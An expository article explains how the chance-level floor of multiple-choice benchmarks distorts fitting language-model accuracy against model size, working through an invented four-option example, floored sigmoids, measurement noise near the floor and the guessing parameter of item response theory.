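# Chance-level floors in multiple-choice benchmarks and the fitting of accuracy against model size

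## Multiple-choice scoring, chance level and scaling curves

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of possible answers, one of which is marked correct. Researchers report a language model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. Many then plot accuracy against the size of the model, or the amount of computation used to train it, and extend the curve to forecast the score of a larger model. A model that has learned nothing still scores about 1/k by guessing on questions with k options, so results on a four-option test start near 25%. Anyone who fits a formula that starts from zero will therefore misread the scores of small models.

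The number of options varies between benchmarks. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposes a testing standard that uses ten benchmarks. Of these, BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande have two options, Social IQa has three, HellaSwag and MMLU have four, and CommonsenseQA has five. The other three have four options for all but a few questions.

### How a language model picks an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The tester has to turn those probabilities into a choice among the options, commonly in one of two ways.

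In the ranked-choice format, which most papers call "cloze", the prompt contains the question but not the options. Gu and colleagues use a school science question about the main material of the Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The tester puts "basalt" after the question and records the probability that the model gives to that text, then does the same with the other three. The option with the highest score is the model's answer. If an option runs over several tokens, its log-probability is a sum:

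ln P(option) = ln P(token 1 | question) + ln P(token 2 | question, token 1) + …

Every extra token adds a negative number to the sum, so longer options tend to score lower. Testers therefore usually divide the sum by the option's length in characters or tokens. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the model gives to the same words without the question, which helps when the right answer is an unusual phrase. No correction suits every test. When Gu and colleagues compared these corrections on 15 models, dividing by characters gave the best HellaSwag score for all 15, and the subtraction gave the best OpenBookQA score for all 15.

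In the letter format, the prompt lists the options under the labels A, B, C and D, and the tester compares only the probabilities of the four letters. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, scored OpenAI's GPT-3 this way when they introduced MMLU, a test of nearly 16,000 questions in 57 subjects. When a commercial model does not expose its probabilities, testers let it write out its answer and grade the text, as *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) describes.

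The choice of format matters most for weak models. Answering by letter requires a model to find the right answer and match it to its label, and small models often cannot do the matching. Gu and colleagues tracked a model with 7 billion parameters through training. Its ranked-choice score on MMLU was informative early on, while its letter score stayed at chance until the model had trained on about 400 billion tokens, then became the higher of the two. They found the same pattern across 15 models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The weakest eight were close to chance by letter and above it by ranking, whereas the strongest, Llama 3 70B, scored 93.7% by letter and only 69.0% by ranking. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for newer models. Ranking was clearly more informative for models with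 2 billion parameters, and its advantage shrank for models with 7 to 9 billion. A flat stretch at the start of an accuracy curve can therefore come from the format as much as from missing knowledge.

Both formats end by scoring each question as simply right or wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how log-probabilities are converted to probabilities and then to shares among the available options, with the question counted as correct only if the right option has the largest share. If the right option's share grows from 0.20 to 0.30 while a wrong option stays at 0.35, the model has improved but still scores 0 on that question.

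### What guessing scores

Take a guesser that ignores the question and picks each of the k options with probability 1/k. The answer key can be as lopsided as one likes. Let q₁, q₂, …, q_k be the shares of questions whose correct answer is the first option, the second, and so on. On the questions where the first option is correct, the guesser picks it with probability 1/k. On the questions where the second is correct, it picks that one with probability 1/k too. The expected accuracy is

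q₁·(1/k) + q₂·(1/k) + … + q_k·(1/k) = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_k)/k = 1/k,

because the shares add up to 1. This average is the chance level. The derivation needs the guesses to be uniform, but it needs nothing from the key. A model that always picks the same position scores that position's share of the key instead, which on two three-option vision tests in *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reached 0.35 and 0.39, and this is one of several reasons why a real floor can differ from 1/k.

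The chance level is an average, and a single guesser's score scatters around it. Each question contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which has variance p(1−p). The mean over n independent questions has variance p(1−p)/n, so its standard error is

√(p(1−p)/n).

For k = 4 and n = 1,000, the standard error of a guesser's accuracy is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 1,000) = 0.0137, or about 1.4 percentage points. The 95% range, 1.96 standard errors either side of 25%, is 22.3% to 27.7%. A thousand questions is realistic, since Gu and colleagues sample 1,000 from most tests that have more than 1,500. Among ten independent guessers on such a test, the luckiest will on average score about 27% and the unluckiest about 23%. If the ten guessers are models of different sizes, and the luckiest is the largest and the unluckiest the smallest, the plot will show an upward trend that is due entirely to chance.

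Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score and warns that the simple formula fails when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. On Anthropic's models, the corrected standard error was about three times the simple one for the reading test DROP, but only 1.1 times for the multiple-choice reading test RACE-H. The formula above therefore underestimates the standard error for some tests.

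Hendrycks and colleagues report MMLU accuracies of 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% for the GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and 43.9% for the model with 175 billion. On the roughly 14,000 test questions, uniform random guessing would score within 0.7 points of 25% in 95% of attempts. Two of the three small models score slightly above that range. A little knowledge could explain this, and so could a preference for an answer letter that is correct somewhat more often than the others. Either way, accuracy barely changes over a fivefold increase in size, then rises by 18 points between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

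### Knowing some answers and guessing the rest

Between pure guessing and a perfect score, the simplest model of a test-taker has two parts. It knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses uniformly on the others. Then

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k.

With 1,000 four-option questions and s = 0.4, the test-taker knows 400 answers and guesses on 600, of which 150 come out right on average. The score is 55%. Solving for s gives

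s = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

which is the rescaled accuracy for a floor of 1/k: 0 at chance level and 1 at a perfect score. A score of 40% on a four-option test corresponds to s = 0.2, and the same s on a two-option test produces a score of 60%. Raw accuracies from tests with different k are hard to compare for this reason. The rescaling stretches the noise as well, by a factor of 1/(1 − 1/k), so the 1.4 points of standard error from above become 1.8.

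Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the formula directly in *ArchitectureIQ*. Test-takers choose which of several training recipes will produce the best small neural network, and the researchers rebuilt the questions with 2, 3, 5 and 10 options. For each of four models, a single value of s fitted the accuracies with an R² (the share of variation that the curve accounts for) of at least 0.94. This somewhat overstates the fit, because one of the five points was k = 1, where every test-taker scores 100% and the formula gives 100% for any s. On the regular three-option version, the best models' accuracy of 76% corresponds to s = 0.64, and the best human researcher's 66% to s = 0.49.

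The value of s can differ from the share of questions whose answers are known. Someone who can rule out two of the four options on every question and then guesses will score 50% on average. The formula converts this to s = 1/3, although that person is certain of no answer. If attractive wrong options lead a model to score below 1/k, s is negative.

### Scaling laws for loss

A scaling law is a formula that links a model's performance to its size, training data or training compute. Size (N) is the number of parameters, data (D) is the number of training tokens, and compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. For language models, a standard approximation is C ≈ 6ND, so training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations.

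The performance measure in the classic laws is loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that with enough data the loss falls as a power of model size:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^α, with α ≈ 0.076 and N_c a constant.

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84. These factors are the same at every starting size because, under a power law, equal ratios in size produce equal ratios in loss.

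The models in that study ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, so on a linear axis every model below 15 million parameters would fall in the leftmost 1% of the plot. A logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same width. If the loss axis is also logarithmic, the power law becomes a straight line with slope −α, which researchers can fit by linear regression, as *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law methods, describes.

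Most later work adds a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable:

L(N) = E + A·N^(−α).

Only the excess over the limiting value, L − E, lies on a straight line. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) report in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out E can make the estimated exponent less than half of its proper value. A wrong limiting value can therefore distort the fit even for loss, which is the easier case. With E included, the fits are very good. In their experiments, the squared error of the power law in model size was 5 to 100 times smaller than that of the best exponential curve, with one exception.

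It is only partly clear why loss changes so smoothly with model size. One reason is that loss averages over a huge number of predictions and has no threshold, so a slightly higher probability on any correct token lowers it. Loss also has a chance level, but this hardly affects the curve. With the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' study, uniform guessing would give a loss of ln 50,257 ≈ 10.8, while their formula gives about 6.9 for the 768-parameter model. Even tiny models learn which words are common, so the curve shows no flat stretch near chance.

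*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) summarises a popular explanation for the shape of the curve, which is that skills have power-law frequencies and models learn the frequent ones first. But when Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks over a random graph, data that contains no power law, the loss still followed one. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) traces the power law for data size to the softmax function, which turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities. The question is open, so forecasts that use the power law rely on an empirical regularity that could bend outside the measured range.

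### Curves for accuracy

A developer cannot tell from a model's loss whether it will pass a chemistry exam. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hinted Scaling Laws* that scaling laws for accuracy itself would let developers tune their designs for the tasks they care about and let safety teams anticipate the scale at which dangerous abilities appear.

The obvious first attempt is to reuse the power law, either for accuracy, as A·N^b with a positive exponent b, or for the error rate, as 1 − accuracy = A·N^(−α). It has few parameters and it worked for loss. But a rising power law eventually passes 100%, and this is the usual argument for an S-shaped curve. The plain sigmoid is

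accuracy = σ(a·log₁₀ N + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

It runs from 0 on the far left to 1 on the far right, crosses 50% where a·log₁₀ N + b = 0, and is steeper the larger a is. Compute can take the place of N. The inverse of σ is the logit,

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is −1.10 at 25%, 0 at 50% and 1.10 at 75%. Taking the logit of every accuracy turns a plain sigmoid into a straight line in log₁₀ N, so two parameters and a linear regression are enough.

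Whether 0 is the right lower limit depends on the test. Van Adrichem and colleagues fix the limits of some of their curves at 0 and 1 because they expect accuracy to fall to zero as models shrink. That is sensible for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with numerical answers, since a random number is almost never correct. However, in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) apply the same curve to ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They model the chance of success on each question as a sigmoid from 0 to 1 in the logarithm of compute, with no allowance for guessing. They judge their pre-training forecasts mainly by whether the forecasts rank training datasets correctly, and a wrong lower limit probably affects these rankings less than it would affect forecasts of the score.

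A rising power law and a plain sigmoid both have the wrong lower limit for forecasting the score. As N shrinks, both approach 0, while accuracy on a k-option test settles near 1/k. A power law for the error rate also fails, because it grows past 1 − 1/k and eventually implies a negative accuracy. The three small GPT-3 models all score close to 25%, which is well up the slope of a plain sigmoid. A sigmoid fitted to them therefore implies that size makes almost no difference, and it predicts about 26% for the 175-billion-parameter model instead of 43.9%. On a test whose floor is 25%, the same three scores show only that the models have not yet risen above the floor, and they don't determine where the rise begins.

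## A constructed four-option test: how the usual fits fail

It is easiest to see what a missing floor does to a forecast when the true curve is known in advance. Take an invented test with four options per question and an invented family of models, whose accuracy depends only on the number of parameters N:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75·σ(2(log₁₀ N − 10)).

These numbers are invented. The curve starts at chance level, 25%, approaches 100% for very large models, and is halfway between the two at 10 billion parameters, where accuracy is 62.5%. For now, "accuracy" means the average over an unlimited supply of questions, so there is no noise.

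An analyst has trained the models with 10⁷, 10⁸ and 10⁹ parameters and wants to forecast the accuracy of the next two, with 10¹⁰ and 10¹¹. The table gives the true accuracy, its logit, and how much the logit rises from one row to the next.

| N | True accuracy | Logit | Rise in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 0.252 | −1.09 | |
| 10⁸ | 0.263 | −1.03 | 0.06 |
| 10⁹ | 0.339 | −0.67 | 0.36 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.625 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
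| 10¹¹ | 0.911 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| 10¹² | 0.987 | 4.29 | 1.97 |

Under a plain sigmoid, every entry in the last column would be the same. Here the last is more than thirty times the first.

The algebra shows where the bend comes from. Let u = e^(2(log₁₀ N − 10)), a quantity that grows by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4 with each tenfold increase in N. Since σ(z) = e^z/(1 + e^z), the invented curve becomes

accuracy = (0.25 + u)/(1 + u) and 1 − accuracy = 0.75/(1 + u).

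Dividing the first by the second gives the odds of a correct answer:

accuracy/(1 − accuracy) = (1 + 4u)/3.

The logit is the logarithm of these odds, ln(1 + 4u) − ln 3. Without guessing, the odds would be u, and the logit would rise by 2 per decade. Guessing adds the 1 in the bracket. At 10⁷ parameters 4u is only 0.01, so the logit is close to −ln 3 = −1.10 and barely changes with model size. At 10¹¹ parameters 4u is about 30, so the 1 hardly matters and the logit rises by nearly 2 per decade.

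### Two forecasts from the three smallest models

The analyst first fits a plain sigmoid, by running a straight line through the three logits. Least squares gives

logit(accuracy) = 0.211·log₁₀ N − 2.619.

Next comes a power law for the error rate, fitted as a straight line through the logarithms of the three errors:

1 − accuracy = 1.17·N^(−0.027).

| N | True accuracy | Plain sigmoid | Power law in error |
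|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ (fitted) | 0.252 | 0.243 | 0.240 |
| 10⁸ (fitted) | 0.263 | 0.283 | 0.286 |
| 10⁹ (fitted) | 0.339 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| 10¹⁰ (forecast) | 0.625 | 0.376 | 0.370 |
| 10¹¹ (forecast) | 0.911 | 0.427 | 0.408 |

Both forecasts for the largest model are roughly 50 percentage points too low, and the fitting method doesn't explain the error. If the analyst minimises squared errors in accuracy instead of in its logit, the sigmoid's forecasts are still 0.38 and 0.43.

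The sigmoid fails because one number, a, controls its steepness everywhere. At an accuracy p, a plain sigmoid rises by about a·p(1 − p) per decade, so a curve that is nearly flat at p = 0.25 must have a small a, which makes it nearly flat at every other accuracy too. With a = 0.211, the fitted curve rises by at most a/4, or 5.3 points per decade, whereas the true curve rises by 28.6 points between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰ parameters. The fitted sigmoid implies that a model needs about 2 × 10²³ parameters to reach the accuracy that the invented family reaches at 10¹¹.

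The power law fails for a different reason. It assumes that the error falls by the same proportion in every decade, which the fit puts at 6%, but the error actually falls by 1.6% over the first decade, 10% over the second, 43% over the third and 76% over the fourth. For large N the error 0.75/(1 + u) approaches a power law with exponent 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87. The fitted exponent of 0.027 is about thirty times too small because the analyst measured it at sizes where that law does not yet hold. Adding a limiting value E, which improves many fits for loss, does not help. On a logarithmic size axis, a decreasing power law is steepest at the left and then levels off, whereas these errors fall faster and faster, and a positive E makes the mismatch worse. The best value is E = 0, which gives the fit the analyst already has.

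Neither fit looks bad on the three models it was made from. The largest miss is 2.0 points for the sigmoid and 2.3 for the power law, and on a test of 1,000 questions the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argue that researchers should judge a scaling law on held-out larger runs, not on how well it fits the observed points. For one image classifier, the exponent that best fitted the observed errors was −0.24, while the one that best predicted the errors with much more data was −0.40. A forecast on real data went wrong in a similar way in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), where a sigmoid fitted directly to MMLU accuracy failed to predict the later rise. The paper attributes this to easy and hard questions following different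 trends, so the floor may be only part of the cause.

### Taking out the guesses

The know-or-guess formula suggests a repair. Suppose that it is s, the share of known answers, that follows the plain sigmoid, and not accuracy. Zero is the right lower limit for s, because a model can know nothing. Substituting s = σ(a·log₁₀ N + b) into accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k gives

accuracy = 1/k + (1 − 1/k)·σ(a·log₁₀ N + b).

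This is the floored sigmoid, and the invented curve is the case k = 4, a = 2, b = −20. To fit it, the analyst runs the substitution backwards. Writing f for the floor, rescaled accuracy is

r = (accuracy − f)/(1 − f), so that 1 − r = (1 − accuracy)/(1 − f).

When the first is divided by the second, the factor 1 − f cancels:

logit(r) = ln((accuracy − f)/(1 − accuracy)).

The right-hand side is the floor-adjusted logit. For the invented test, accuracy − 0.25 = 0.75u/(1 + u) and 1 − accuracy = 0.75/(1 + u), so their ratio is u. The logarithm of u is 2(log₁₀ N − 10), which is a straight line in log₁₀ N.

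| N | Rescaled accuracy | Floor-adjusted logit |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 0.0025 | −6 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0180 | −4 |
| 10⁹ | 0.1192 | −2 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.5000 | 0 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.8808 | 2 |
| 10¹² | 0.9820 | 4 |

A line through the first three rows predicts the others exactly. Test theory uses the same step for exam questions, with a person's ability in place of log₁₀ N (Chang, 2012, *Adaptive Item Calibration Via A Sequential Two-Stage Design*). In language-model research, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) rescales multiple-choice accuracy before fitting it to compute, and *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) fits the floor-adjusted logit.

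The result is perfect because the invented accuracies came from a floored sigmoid, and real models may not follow this curve. Requiring only that a curve start at the guessing level is a much weaker condition, and researchers recognised it early. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) required that error approach the random-guess level as the model or its training set shrinks to nothing. For a classifier with equally common classes, they set that level at (number of classes − 1)/(number of classes), which is 0.75 for four. A sum of power laws cannot meet this requirement, so they wrapped theirs in a second function, which they say they chose for convenience, that bends it towards the guessing level.

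How much does such a choice matter? With unlimited training data and no irreducible error, the formula of Rosenfeld and colleagues reduces to

1 − accuracy = 0.75/√(1 + (N/N₀)^(2β)),

where N₀ and β are constants to fit. It has the correct floor and the correct ceiling. Fitted to the three smallest invented models, it reproduces each accuracy to within 0.1 points. Yet it forecasts 0.58 at 10¹⁰ and 0.82 at 10¹¹, against true values of 0.625 and 0.911. That is far better than the fits without a floor, but the 9-point error at 10¹¹ comes entirely from the shape of the bend. Models near chance reveal almost nothing about that shape, even with noise-free scores.

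Alabdulmohsin and colleagues use a more flexible form:

(ε − ε∞)/(ε₀ − ε)^α = β·N^c.

Here ε is the error, ε₀ the error of random guessing and ε∞ the error that remains at unlimited size, while α, β and c are constants with c negative. In the original paper, N is usually the amount of training data. Setting α = 0 gives a power law plus a constant. Setting α = 1 and ε∞ = 0 gives the floored sigmoid, and the invented family then has c = −0.87.

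They too tested their form on a constructed problem with a known answer. They trained a simple classifier to sort random points on a sphere in 100 dimensions into two classes, with a fifth of the labels deliberately wrong, so no classifier could get below 20% error. The error stayed near the guessing level at first, then dropped quickly, and only later followed a power law. The power law plus a constant extrapolated well only when it was fitted entirely to points from the last stage. Their flexible form extrapolated well from all the starting points they tried. In their wider experiments, it made little difference whether they fixed ε₀ at the guessing level or fitted it.

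### Noise near the floor

So far the analyst has known each accuracy exactly, but a test with 1,000 questions gives only an estimate. The smallest model's true accuracy is only 0.19 percentage points above chance, and the standard error is 1.4 points. Its measured score is therefore at or below 0.25 about 46% of the time. The floor-adjusted logit is then undefined, because it would be the logarithm of zero or of a negative number. The same happens to the 10⁸ model about 18% of the time. If the two scores vary independently, the analyst will lose at least one of the three data points in more than half of all attempts.

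Leaving out the undefined points biases the fit, because the scores that remain are the ones that happened to come out high. When the smallest model scores above 25%, it averages about 26.2%, so its excess over chance appears about six times as large as it really is. This makes the left end of the line too high, and so its slope is too low. Krajewski and colleagues leave out every run less than 5 percentage points above chance, because those scores vary too much. That rule is safer, but here it would keep only the 10⁹ model, which isn't enough to fit a line.

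Even a score that does have a logit can badly distort the forecast. Suppose the smallest model answers 266 of the 1,000 questions correctly, about one standard error above its true accuracy, while the other two models' scores equal their true accuracies. The smallest model's floor-adjusted logit is then ln(0.016/0.734) = −3.8 instead of −6. The line fitted to the three points forecasts 0.39 at 10¹⁰ and 0.53 at 10¹¹, so this ordinary sampling error removes most of the improvement from adjusting for the floor.

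The reason is the steepness of the transformation. A small change in accuracy is multiplied by

(1 − f)/((accuracy − f)(1 − accuracy))

on its way to the floor-adjusted logit. At 10¹⁰ parameters this factor is about 5. At 10⁹ it is 13, at 10⁸ it is 75, and at 10⁷ it is 540. Dividing by a tiny excess over the floor magnifies the noise by as much as it magnifies the signal.

More questions help, but slowly. For the excess to equal two standard errors, the analyst needs

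n = 4·accuracy·(1 − accuracy)/(accuracy − 0.25)²

questions, which is about 110 for the 10⁹ model, 4,300 for the 10⁸ model and 219,000 for the 10⁷ model. Close to the floor, each tenfold reduction in model size multiplies the requirement by about fifty. And 219,000 questions only bring the expected excess up to two standard errors, so the measured excess would still fall short of that mark about half the time. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result takes about 430,000 questions, more than 25 times as many as MMLU has.

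For models that answer by random sampling, Miller describes an easier way to reduce noise: ask each question several times and average the results. If a model is purely guessing, all of the noise comes from sampling, so repeating questions works nearly as well as adding new ones. But the ranked-choice and letter formats involve no sampling, so asking again produces the same answer.

A better method avoids the undefined logits by leaving the scores untransformed and finding the slope and midpoint that make the observed numbers of right and wrong answers most probable. It can handle a score of 0.247 because the fitted curve stays above 0.25 and the shortfall is attributed to bad luck. Scores near the floor rightly get very little weight. Software for this exists in the study of perception, where observers pick which of several alternatives contains a faint signal. Knoblauch's *Links for Binomial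 Family for m-alternative Forced-choice* documents functions for the statistical language R that take the number of alternatives as given and leave only the location and slope to be fitted.

This method uses the data efficiently, but 1,000 questions per model are too few for a precise fit. Even with the right floor, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 1.0 for a slope of 2. The 95% range for accuracy is 0.33 to 0.92 at 10¹⁰ parameters and 0.33 to almost 1 at 10¹¹. With 14,000 questions per model, roughly the size of the MMLU test, the range at 10¹⁰ narrows to 0.52 to 0.73, provided that the floored sigmoid is the right curve.

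### A floor, a slope and a midpoint

Far below the midpoint, σ(z) is almost equal to e^z. With slope a and midpoint m (the value of log₁₀ N at which rescaled accuracy is one half), the floored sigmoid there is approximately

accuracy ≈ f + (1 − f)·e^(a(log₁₀ N − m)).

The slope and midpoint appear only in the second term. If that term is much smaller than the standard error for every model tested, the scores determine f but show only that the rise has not begun. A steep curve with a nearby midpoint fits such scores as well as a shallow curve with a distant one. For example, a curve with slope 1 and midpoint 12 gives accuracies of 0.255 and 0.263 at 10⁷ and 10⁸ parameters, while the true curve gives 0.252 and 0.263. No test of ordinary length could separate the two at these sizes, yet at 10¹¹ parameters the first curve gives 0.45 and the true curve gives 0.91.

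The 10⁹ model does distinguish the two curves, because the shallower one would put it at 0.286 instead of 0.339. But one model above the floor can't determine both the slope and the midpoint. The analyst still needs the 10⁸ model's excess of 1.3 points to estimate the slope, which is why the slope is so uncertain.

If the floor is also unknown, the analyst has three unknowns and three scores. A curve with three free parameters can usually pass through three points exactly, noise included, leaving no data to check the fit. The fit is also sensitive to an error of one percentage point in the floor, which is less than the standard error of a single score. With noise-free scores and an assumed floor of 0.24 instead of 0.25, the repaired fit forecasts 0.46 at 10¹⁰ and 0.66 at 10¹¹. An assumed floor of 0.26 puts the smallest model below the floor, where its logit is undefined.

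Exam researchers usually face the reverse problem. They have plenty of people around the midpoint of a question but few who know nothing, so they struggle to estimate the floor. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) reports that adding questions doesn't solve this, since each question has its own floor, and that only more low-scoring people can help. For questions that over about 90% of people answer correctly, the paper advises fixing the floor at one over the number of options. Scaling researchers have many low-scoring models but lack the rest of the curve. Fixing the floor removes one unknown for them too, as long as the value is right.

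Once the floor is fixed, Chang recommends estimating the slope and midpoint from models whose rescaled accuracy is 17.6% and 82.4%, equally far below and above the midpoint. In the invented family, those models have 1.7 billion and 59 billion parameters and score 38% and 87%. This is a problem for a forecaster because the larger model is one of those whose cost the forecast was meant to avoid.

A fit can fail even with the right floor, because scores near the floor carry little information about the curve. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a plain sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, where a lower limit of zero is reasonable. Both models scored near zero, which left the slope of the curve almost unconstrained. The fitted curve predicted close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%. In the constructed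 test, by contrast, the wrong floor flattened the forecasts, so the error can go in either direction.

The analyst knows that the invented family's ceiling is 1, but on a real test with faulty answer keys the ceiling is a fourth unknown. Results from small models contain even less information about it than about the midpoint. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found a similar problem in estimating the limiting value of loss. Independent estimates, each from 128 training runs on models with 4 to 34 million parameters, varied greatly, and the paper concludes that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off.

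A single model from the steep part of the curve constrains the fit as much as a great many at the bottom. Training the 10¹⁰ model and testing it on 1,000 questions narrows the 95% range for the 10¹¹ model's accuracy from 0.33–1.00 to 0.87–0.94.

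## Exams for people: the guessing parameter in test theory

Examiners have adjusted multiple-choice scores for guessing since the early 1900s, according to the thesis *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*. Frary (1988) explains in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* that many educators thought points from lucky guesses were undeserved, and that multiple-choice scores seemed too high compared with scores on similar short-answer tests.

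### The correction for guessing

On a four-option test, blind guessing produces about one right answer for every three wrong ones. Three wrong answers therefore suggest one lucky hit, and the examiner takes off one point for every three. With R right answers, W wrong answers and k options,

corrected score = R − W/(k − 1).

A blank counts as neither right nor wrong, and guessing blindly instead of leaving a blank does not change the corrected score on average. In one of Frary's examples, someone taking a 40-question, four-option test gets 18 right and 6 wrong and leaves 16 blank, so the corrected score is 18 − 6/3 = 16. If this person had guessed blindly on the blanks, they would on average have gotten 4 more right and 12 more wrong, for a corrected score of 22 − 18/3 = 16.

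Language models tested in the ranked-choice or letter format never leave a blank, so R + W equals the number of questions n. Writing p = R/n for accuracy, and dividing the corrected score by n, gives

p − (1 − p)/(k − 1) = (kp − 1)/(k − 1) = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k),

where the last step divides top and bottom by k. This is the rescaled accuracy for a floor of 1/k. The person who guessed at the blanks has an accuracy of 22/40 = 55% and a rescaled accuracy of 16/40 = 0.4.

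When nobody leaves blanks, the correction can't change anyone's rank, because every score goes through the same linear transformation.

### A curve for each question

The correction treats all questions alike. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind most large exams, gives each question (or "item") its own curve, which relates a person's ability θ to the probability of a right answer. Its standard curve for multiple-choice questions is the three-parameter logistic model:

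P = c + (1 − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

Ability usually has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some reference population. The difficulty b is the ability at which P is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination a sets the steepness of the curve, which has slope a(1 − c)/4 at θ = b. The guessing parameter c is the lower limit that P approaches at very low ability. The US national school assessment, NAEP, uses this model for its multiple-choice questions, as the education statistics agency NCES documents in *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model*.

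The formula goes back to Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*. He supposed that a person of ability θ knows the answer with probability F(θ) and otherwise guesses, succeeding with probability c. This is the know-or-guess formula with F in place of s and c in place of 1/k:

P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F.

He first used the cumulative normal curve for F, then the logistic curve, which is easier to work with. The two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere if the logistic exponent is multiplied by 1.7, and many texts on testing still include that factor.

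Take a five-option question with a = 1.5, b = 1 and c = 0.2, leaving out the 1.7.

| Ability θ | Knows the answer | Guesses it | Probability correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.011 | 0.198 | 0.209 |
| 0 | 0.182 | 0.164 | 0.346 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.036 | 0.854 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.009 | 0.962 |

A correct answer to this question is a guess 95% of the time for someone with an ability of −2, and 4% of the time for someone with an ability of 2. Test theorists measure how much a question helps in estimating ability by its Fisher information, which is the squared slope of the curve divided by P(1 − P). At θ = −2, guessing cuts the information to about a twenty-fourth of what the same question would provide with c = 0. At θ = 2, guessing leaves about three quarters of the information. Computerised adaptive tests choose each next question to maximise Fisher information at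 the current estimate of ability, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes.

Replacing ability, θ, with the logarithm of model size, log₁₀ N, turns Birnbaum's curve into the floored sigmoid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes this substitution explicitly, sets c to 1/k and applies the curve to the score on a whole group of questions.

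A benchmark score averages many question curves, and the average need not have their shape. Suppose that half the questions in a four-option test have b = −2 and half have b = 2, all with a = 2 and c = 0.25. The average then climbs from 25% to about 62%, stays almost flat around θ = 0, and climbs again. Benchmark fits also replace ability with model size on the horizontal axis. Birnbaum pointed out that the shape of a single question's curve is a convention, because nobody observes ability directly and one can stretch its scale until any rising curve becomes logistic. Data can contradict the formula only when there are at least two questions. Model size is a measured number with a fixed scale, so a floored sigmoid in log₁₀ N can be wrong even for one question.

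### Guesses and lapses

Researchers who study perception use a curve with adjustable limits at both ends. In a typical experiment, an observer has to pick which of two displays contains a faint pattern of strength x. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, write the probability of a correct response as

P = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·F(x),

where F rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the floor, which they fix at 1/k when the observer must choose among k alternatives. The lapse rate λ reflects errors that observers make however strong the pattern is, for example because they blink. The ceiling is therefore 1 − λ.

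Fixing the ceiling at 1 can badly distort the slope, as Wichmann and Hill show with an observer tested 50 times at each of six pattern strengths. After the observer has answered 49 of 49 trials correctly at the greatest strength, the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its midpoint. On the fiftieth trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong. Under the first curve, an error at that strength had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. With the ceiling fixed at 1, the curve can make the error more probable only by becoming shallower, and the slope drops to 0.560. If the ceiling is instead 1 − λ, with λ free to vary between 0 and 0.06, the fit gives a λ of 0.014 and a slope of 1.062, close to the original.

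Faulty answer keys can also make the fitted slope of a scaling curve too low, because a strong model loses points on questions it answered correctly and the fit assumes a ceiling of 1. Test theory's counterpart to the lapse rate is a fourth parameter that sets the upper limit below 1. Świst, in *Item analysis and evaluation using a four-parameter logistic model*, justifies this parameter by the careless mistakes of able people, and notes that its reputation for complexity has held back research on it.

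### Partial knowledge and attractive wrong answers

This arithmetic is sound if people either know an answer or guess blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible".

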